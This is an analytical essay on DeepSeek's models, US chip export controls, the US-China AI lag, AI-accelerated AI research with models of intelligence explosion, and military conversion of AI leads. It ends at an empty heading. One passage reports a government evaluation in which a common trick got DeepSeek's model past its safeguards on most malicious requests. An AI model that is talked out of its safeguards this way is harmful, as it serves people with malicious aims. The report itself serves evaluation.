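In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the company's own tests. R1, which added long reasoning to V3, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek spent the rest of the year on updates: a revised V3 in March, a revised R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Its next generation, V4, came out on 24 April 2026, 15 months after R1.

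### What was new in R1

OpenAI kept the recipe for its first reasoning model secret. DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which they trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. They gave it no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, a program checked which were right, and training made the better answers more likely. The size of the adjustment for each answer depended on

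A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Comparing answers with each other is cheap, because it avoids training a second model to estimate how well the first should do.

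R1-Zero's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own steps. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training on general tasks.

R1 provided new public evidence that automatic checking could produce reasoning ability, though the ability itself was not new. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called V3 the real innovation and said R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's work. He also thought R1 came at a time when catching up was unusually easy. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could catch up cheaply.

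### Where the $6 million figure comes from

Many reports in January 2025 said that DeepSeek had built its model for about $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours DeepSeek's chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
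|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final refinement | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which its cluster of 2,048 H800s could complete in 57 days. The figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted a similar total, about 2.5 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, took 30.84 million hours on H100s. Most of that elevenfold difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, whereas V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion.

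The $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run, so it was a mistake to treat it as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek said plainly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out failed runs, salaries, the purchase of the chips and the reasoning training that produced R1. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times as much. That estimate rests on anonymous sources, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the cost of the final run.

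A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which makes V3 perhaps five to ten times cheaper. For anyone judging a rival, the $5.6 million is roughly the cost of repeating a known design once the chips and staff are in place. The server estimate is closer to the cost of getting them in place.

### The reaction

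On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, which cut the company's market value by $589 billion. The previous record for a one-day loss, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. The Nasdaq fell by more than 3 per cent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

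Some commentators dismissed R1 as Chinese propaganda. CSIS rejects that because researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of R1's results. Supporters and opponents of export controls both used R1 as evidence for their side. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump later directed CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Republican chair of the House China committee wrote a letter accusing Nvidia of having helped DeepSeek improve its model.

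DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, joined other technology executives at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. Chinese officials also encouraged the company to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

### Was the American lead an illusion?

The Dispatch's *AI's Emerging Paradox* (2025) argued that R1 challenged the assumption that leading AI needs enormous computing resources, because it matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares seem to have thought the same. If the American lead had been an illusion, DeepSeek's next models should have matched new American ones on independent tests, and demand for Nvidia's chips should have weakened.

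Neither happened. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every one, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. DeepSeek's price advantage had also gone, since one American model did similar work for 35 per cent less on average. (V4 won it back, costing less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.)

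CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The difference matters to customers but is poor evidence of a lead, because it mostly reflects how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. The test results support the conclusion that DeepSeek was clearly behind eight months after R1, which is narrower than the Commerce Secretary's claim that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates".

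DeepSeek's claims about its models were stronger than outside tests supported. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a document retrieval paper, summarizes V3.2 as level with GPT-5 in December 2025. Yet CAISI judged that V4, released more than four months later, was only about as good as GPT-5. DeepSeek was more modest about V4, estimating in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months, but this was still a smaller gap than CAISI's estimate of eight months.

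Demand for chips didn't weaken either. Nvidia closed at a value of $5 trillion on the day V4 came out, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* (2026). That was more than 70 per cent above its value after the January 2025 fall. So this reading was mostly wrong. It was right that a Chinese company could come close with far less compute, but that fell far short of ending the lead.

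### Had export controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because engineers with few chips learn to use them well. If so, we would expect Chinese laboratories to have kept producing strong models with increasingly efficient methods, and a shortage of American chips not to have held them back much.

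The first two predictions held up well. Chinese companies stayed within months of the leaders. When handling a million tokens of text, V4 needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation per token and a tenth of its working memory. Scarcity probably shaped some of DeepSeek's methods. An analyst cited by CSIS observed that many of V3's techniques suit chips with slow connections between them, and slow connections were the H800's main handicap.

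It is harder to show that scarcity was the cause. Heim and Huang suggest in *DeepSeek* that the company may have learned to use few chips by first experimenting on many. American developers also look for ways to use less compute, and can apply them on much larger clusters. Liang said that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result, because their training and their use of data were each half as efficient.

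The third prediction failed. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips and run into persistent technical problems. Even with Huawei's engineers on site, the team couldn't complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for answering users. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) gives the training problems as the main reason the launch slipped from May.

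Whether the controls failed also depends on what they were for, so the claim that they did was about half right. They didn't stop China from building good models, but DeepSeek's year with Huawei's chips suggests they had some success in making progress slower and more expensive.

### Had the controls not yet had time to work?

Other analysts thought it was too early to tell. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains that Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 controls, although it matched the H100's performance, and that Washington didn't ban it until October 2023. If DeepSeek had been limited to the weaker H20, it would have had to train on chips with 6.7 times worse computational performance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argued that the controls hadn't yet fully taken effect, partly because Nvidia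 had only just begun delivering its next-generation Blackwell chips to American customers. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to upgrade or expand their data centres, and they expected the chip shortage to hurt most in serving large numbers of users.

If they were right, DeepSeek should have struggled with its next generation, and China's lag should have grown. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes a serious training failure in mid-2025 and a slow migration to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek also postponed adding image generation, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. When it launched V4, it warned that a shortage of advanced chips limited how many requests the larger version could handle, and that prices would fall once Huawei shipped more chips. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around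 R1's release and has grown since.

This evidence is weakest on which chips trained V4. DeepSeek reports testing one of V4's inference techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but that doesn't show which chips trained the model. ChinaTalk concludes that they were Nvidia's and says DeepSeek had been limited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800. But in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior American official said DeepSeek used banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had earlier relayed a report that smugglers dismantled Blackwell servers in other countries and shipped them to China.

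If ChinaTalk is right, the controls kept DeepSeek a generation behind. The official's account implies that DeepSeek evaded the controls, though a company that takes such a risk presumably can't get what it needs legally. In both accounts, DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia more than two years after Washington closed the H800 loophole, so V4 is no evidence that China can train a leading model without American technology.

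DeepSeek's delay also had causes other than a shortage of chips. Core researchers left for Tencent, ByteDance and other companies, and the lab had neglected to build a business that could pay for larger models. Chinese officials had also pushed it to use Huawei's chips before they were ready for the job. Other Chinese companies kept releasing strong models in the meantime.

This reading was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the effect was modest and hard to separate from DeepSeek's own problems. The reading also needs a deadline, because without one its supporters can explain away any Chinese success by saying "not yet". Amodei gave one when he wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models in 2026 or 2027, at least for a time. China's total stock of AI chips now has a rated speed equal to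 about 3 million H100s, spread over many companies, and its models are months behind. Neither an American monopoly nor parity has clearly arrived, with a year left before the deadline.

### Was it ordinary progress?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with expectations. He guessed that better methods and hardware cut the cost of a given ability about fourfold each year. V3 was also weaker than the American models of a year earlier, by a factor he generously put at two, so normal progress would have made it about eight times cheaper than they were. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits the "few $10M's" he gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues measured, the figure would be about $33 million, which also fits, so the argument doesn't depend on his fourfold guess.

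CSIS agrees that the savings were on trend but says the surprise was that they came from a Chinese laboratory. The phrase "ordinary progress" understates the importance of this, because savings that are unremarkable for the industry can still show that one country has become a more serious competitor.

If this reading was right, American companies would adopt the same savings and spend them on larger models, and the American lead would reappear with the next releases. Both predictions held up well, as GPT-5's results and Nvidia's sales show. Amodei's estimate that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind also looks accurate, since it is close to the 8 to 10 months that later analysts measured on private tests and to CAISI's eight months for V4.

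Amodei predicted that several companies could build good reasoning models only for a short time, until spending on reinforcement learning grew beyond what the followers could afford. That prediction has held up poorly, since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all still make such models nearly two years later. He also had reasons to play down R1, because he runs a competitor and was campaigning for tighter controls. Even so, his reading was the most accurate of the four.

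### Why a single release misleads

R1 could not settle the argument by itself, because all four readings made a model like it about equally likely. A strong, cheap Chinese model was likely if the American lead was an illusion, but also if costs were falling on trend and DeepSeek already had its H800s. The evidence that distinguished the readings came later, from DeepSeek's troubles with Huawei's chips, CAISI's tests and the next American releases.

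The timing of the attention made matters worse. Because the backward-looking gap keeps growing between releases, launch day shows a follower at its closest to the leader. If a follower releases models at regular intervals,

average gap = gap on release day + half the time between releases

Suppose a follower releases a model every six months and is four months behind the leader at each launch. Its gap grows to ten months before the next launch returns it to four, so the average gap is seven months. Newspapers write about the launches, so their readers see the four-month figure rather than the average.

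R1 fits this pattern. It was 4.3 months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model when it came out. If no Chinese company had released anything better before V4, the gap would have reached about 19 months. Updates from DeepSeek and new models from its rivals prevented that, which is why an estimate of a country's lag has to include all its companies. Anyone who watched only DeepSeek would have thought China had nearly caught up in January 2025 and stalled by the autumn. By June 2026 the best open-weight model was probably Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found it similar to an American model from the previous December, which implies a lag of about six months.

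R1 also made China look closer to the US than it was, because it came out when the method behind it was new and a little spending still produced large gains. A follower's first success with such a method is weak evidence that it can keep up once the leader has spent heavily on it. A better estimate would average the gap over at least two release cycles on each side, using tests that neither side's developers chose. An analyst in January 2025 would have had to wait at least until August, when GPT-5 and V3.1 came out.

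The same dispute returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) described renewed doubts about America's vast spending on data centres, although analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 was about five months behind at launch, slightly further than R1 had been.

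## Whether AI research done by AI makes a lead grow

Diffusion has kept Chinese developers within months of American ones, but it might not keep them that close if AI systems took over AI research. The best models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner, and those would speed up research again. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to bring dominance conclude that the gap could then only grow, so even a small lead would become insurmountable.

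The main reason a follower might fear a lag of only a few months is that AI research done by AI could make the lag grow. For that to happen, AI research must accelerate itself and the leader must keep most of the benefit. Evidence for the acceleration became much stronger in 2026, but evidence that the leader keeps the benefit is still thin. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those cycles are just beginning, but at the end of 2026 Chinese developers are still only months behind.

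### When progress speeds itself up

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and Daniel Eth set out the argument in 2025. They also co-wrote the fullest recent version, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They concentrate on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training procedures. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take longer because factories have to make them.

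AI systems that do research run on chips, so if their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Once models reach expert level while using about as much compute as today's models, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

The balance depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, then

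length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

The next doubling of software efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, that is, if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes six months |
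|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.8 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.6 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months of full automation.

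The argument is weakest on compute for experiments, because researchers have to test their ideas and better software doesn't add chips. If researchers and experiments matter equally and compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 41 per cent (a factor of the square root of 2). Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 2, which is just above the top of the estimated range.

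Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. But researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. Developers are also still buying chips, so progress could speed up for a time even if better software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

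### A lead in time and a lead in capability

Faster progress can make the leader's advantage larger without making it last longer. Suppose the follower is always seven months behind. When the frontier rises by 15 index points a year, the follower trails by about 9 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If both sides double their pace to 30 points a year, the same seven-month gap grows to about 18 points.

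If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a seven-month lag would be worth nearly six years of progress at today's pace. A leader could therefore become far stronger than its rival while its lead in time stayed the same. It would still have only seven months to use each new capability before the follower had it too.

The lead in time grows only if the follower fails to match the leader's new pace. The table below shows what happens if the leader doubles its speed to 30 points a year and the follower stays at 15.

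| Months since the leader sped up | Capability gap | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 points | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 | 18 points | 7 months | 14 months |
| 12 | 24 points | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 39 points | 15.5 months | 31 months |

The backward-looking gap, the one analysts usually publish, stays the same for the first seven months because the follower is still making the progress that the leader made at the old speed. The forward-looking gap doubles over the same period.

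### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. In 2026 it assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

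The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

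METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, although it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The Bot Mutiny summary lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. An outsider would need both in order to judge whether the acceleration will produce further acceleration.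 Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check the analysis behind that finding.

A doubling of speed does not prove that there is a feedback loop. *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on Epoch's index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, when AI did far less of the research. If a doubling had a 0.8 chance of appearing this year with a feedback loop and a 0.3 chance without one, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.7, which is moderate support for a feedback loop.

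The result is also better evidence about Anthropic's past than about its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Neither figure measures whether American developers' lead over Chinese ones is growing.

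In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of model improvement. She is at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted material. Models improve through extra training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

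Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports deserve little weight. In a trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it made them faster. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

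If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, her calculation supports the objection about compute as well as the case for acceleration, because making researchers ten times faster would have only doubled the speed of progress.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR published its study, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus of 10 November. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The statement is relevant to compounding because the threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

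Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic doesn't say in the prospectus which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

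Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Whether the figure is 1.97 or 2 hardly matters to a rival government, although it does matter for a company's safety policy.

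The statement is a forecast by a company with an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI. A company selling shares on that basis has a reason to persuade investors that it is getting close. It also has some reason not to overstate its progress, because its policy calls for closer monitoring and more security research once the threshold is reached. The statement is therefore useful evidence that people with inside knowledge expect acceleration to continue, but not that Anthropic or the United States will keep the benefit.

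### Whether Chinese developers are speeding up too

No comparable study of a Chinese laboratory appears to exist, and public scores are too imprecise to substitute for one. The best Chinese score on Epoch's index rose at about 12 points a year between Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the uncertainty in Qwen3-Max's score alone means the true pace could have been anywhere from about 3 to 19 points a year.

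The size of the lag gives better, though indirect, evidence. Suppose Chinese developers were seven months behind in October 2025, and American developers then doubled their pace while the Chinese pace stayed the same. By December 2026 the backward-looking gap would have reached 10.5 months. If the American pace had risen to only 1.4 times its earlier rate, the gap would have been nine months.

The measured gaps are shorter, at about five months for K3 in July and six to seven months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, even after adding four months because public tests overstate its ability. So Chinese developers have probably sped up too, unless American companies are keeping much more of their progress unreleased than they used to.

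Distillation and rented American chips could also have raised China's pace, so the increase doesn't prove that AI is doing the research there. But Chinese developers do have the means to automate research, since K3 can write software about as well as the American models that were on sale when it came out.

### What might keep the lead from growing

Limits on compute would slow the leader but could slow a follower with fewer chips even more. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which a laboratory finds new methods is proportional to the square root of the product of its research labour and its compute for experiments. A follower with equally good human researchers and a seventh of the leader's compute would find methods at 38 per cent of the leader's rate. If AI did all the research, the follower would also have only a seventh of the researchers, because they too would run on its chips, and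 its rate would fall to 14 per cent of the leader's. America's advantage in chips would then matter more relative to China's large supply of engineers.

Other bottlenecks would slow both sides. Large training runs can take three months or more, and a laboratory can't learn how a model turned out until it has trained it. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how much research speeds up when coding gets faster but other work remains the bottleneck. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant would only double the pace of their work. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They also judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

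Diminishing returns tend to favour the follower, because only the leader has to find the next, harder improvement. Followers also get research assistants that are nearly as good as the leader's. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace over a year, in equal monthly steps. A follower whose assistants are seven months behind would end the year working at about 1.4 times the leader's original pace. The leader would still pull ahead while the acceleration lasted, but much more slowly than if the follower had no AI help. This assumes the follower can run as many assistants as it needs, which is doubtful if it is short of chips.

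Leaked methods would help the follower too. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's study only makes sense if other developers could use what Anthropic removed. But copying takes time, so it can keep the follower from falling further behind in months while the capability gap still grows. If a method still takes six months to spread when research is moving ten times as fast, the follower will stay six months behind while the capability gap becomes ten times as large.

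On present evidence, AI has made AI research faster and may well speed it up further. The steady lag suggests that the leader's advantage in time has not grown much so far. A follower has more reason to worry that a lead of a few months could come to mean a larger gap in capability.

### What would reveal a compounding lead, and how late

The clearest sign that AI research done by AI is making a lead grow would be a forward-looking gap that kept widening on unpublished tests over several rounds of releases. The evidence would be stronger if the leader was also getting more capability from each unit of compute. Suppose the leader began to halve the compute it needed for a given result every four months, then every three, while the follower still took the historical eight. That would be hard to explain without a feedback loop that the follower lacked. If both sped up equally, AI research would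 be accelerating, but the lead, measured in time, would not be growing.

The figures that companies tend to publish are less useful. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. By another Anthropic measure, AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The second figure is more informative because it covers more than programming. But both describe how the company works, and neither shows how much faster its models are improving or whether a rival has done the same. A single very strong model is also weak evidence, since a developer can produce one by spending more on training.

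Outsiders may learn of a compounding lead long after it begins, because the leader's newest models are not yet public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models make the acceleration much clearer. Epoch's scores for American models rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by about 17 points a year from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the public frontier also showed no acceleration halfway through the year that METR studied.

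The tests are also getting worse at detecting change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Even a company with full access to its own data can be slow to notice a change. According to Zinner, Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

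Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Existing rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. Without such reports, a government has to wait for the backward-looking gap to change. If the lag starts at seven months, the gap won't change until seven months after the leader speeds up, and companies then need time to release the models and evaluators need time to test them. A compounding lead could therefore be about a year old before it showed in public scores.

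## Whether an AI lead becomes military dominance

A better model has no military effect until a country has turned the model's capability into military or economic power, a process called conversion. Someone has to find a use for the model, and engineers have to build and test a system around it. The armed forces then have to buy the system, train with it and change how they fight, while the enemy looks for ways to counter it. A lead of a few months can disappear before these steps are complete.

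Nuclear weapons make dominance harder still. A state that can destroy its enemy's cities even after losing every conventional battle is dangerous to attack, so between nuclear powers an AI lead would be decisive only if it removed that ability. Evidence from 2026 shows AI leads turning quickly into hacking ability, but no public evidence shows that AI has made a major nuclear arsenal vulnerable.

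### From a better model to a usable force

If two countries want to field the same AI-based system, the time for which the leader has it alone is roughly

months of advantage = lag in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the follower's models are seven months behind the leader's. If both armed forces take three years to adopt a new system, the leader has it alone for seven months. If the follower takes only two years, it fields the system five months before the leader does. If the follower takes five years, the leader's advantage lasts 31 months. Differences in adoption time can therefore outweigh the gap between the models.

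In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes such differences to adoption capacity, a state's ability to supply the money and organisational change that an innovation requires. Britain's Royal Navy pioneered the aircraft carrier at the end of the First World War. By the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it in carrier warfare, partly because British admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. AI models are cheap compared with carriers and companies already sell them, so organisational change is likely to be harder to supply than money.

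In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how troops use their weapons, which he calls force employment. Armies that disperse, hide, and coordinate infantry with armour and artillery suffer much less from superior weapons. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British forces had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through a defence in depth. In the 1991 Gulf War, American technology was devastating against Iraqi units that had dug in badly and posted too few lookouts. By the same reasoning, AI-assisted targeting would do most harm to an enemy that left its forces exposed.

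In an essay for Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon describes the same difficulty inside the leader's own institutions. An AI might produce a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small disputes about design and use. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state makes its arms industry much more efficient, which depends more on politics and organisation than on AI. He also expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

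Early adopters can still gain advantages that could matter a great deal in a regional war without giving either side general dominance. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Commanders also have to learn how far to trust a new system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes an early period in which people expect more from a technology than it can deliver and stop looking for its errors. A military can misuse a model during this period. Later the technology may become better than its users believe, and the military can then underuse it.

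American forces used Maven, a system that applies AI to finding and selecting targets, in the 2026 war on Iran. Targeting became faster, but the campaign included serious errors, and how much the software contributed to them remains unclear. Faster targeting produces more mistakes unless accuracy also improves. If one target in 200 is wrong, a force that strikes 40 targets a day makes a mistake every five days, and one that strikes 400 makes two a day. The war is evidence that AI has entered ordinary military use, but it is poor evidence about dominance over a peer, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and its forces are much weaker than China's.

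### What a decisive strategic advantage would require

Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, North Korea would still be dangerous to invade.

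*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. The definition comes from a paper by Coates that was still unpublished in February 2026. According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to yield such an advantage, because a set of demanding technical conditions would all have to hold.

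Patell and Guest do not list those conditions, but they say that any set would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. In practice, the leader would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's nuclear forces and stop whatever survived. It would also need to know beforehand that both would work, and to finish before the rival adapted. To keep its position indefinitely, the leader would have to repeat this against every new countermeasure.

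Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests asking whether a proposed route to military dominance relies on technology that experts already consider plausible, what materials it needs, how long the breakout would take, and what could counter it. A claim that AI will produce a "wonder weapon" usually leaves most of these questions unanswered. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even with such weapons, a powerful state would face important limits on its ability to turn military strength into the political outcomes it wants.

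### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

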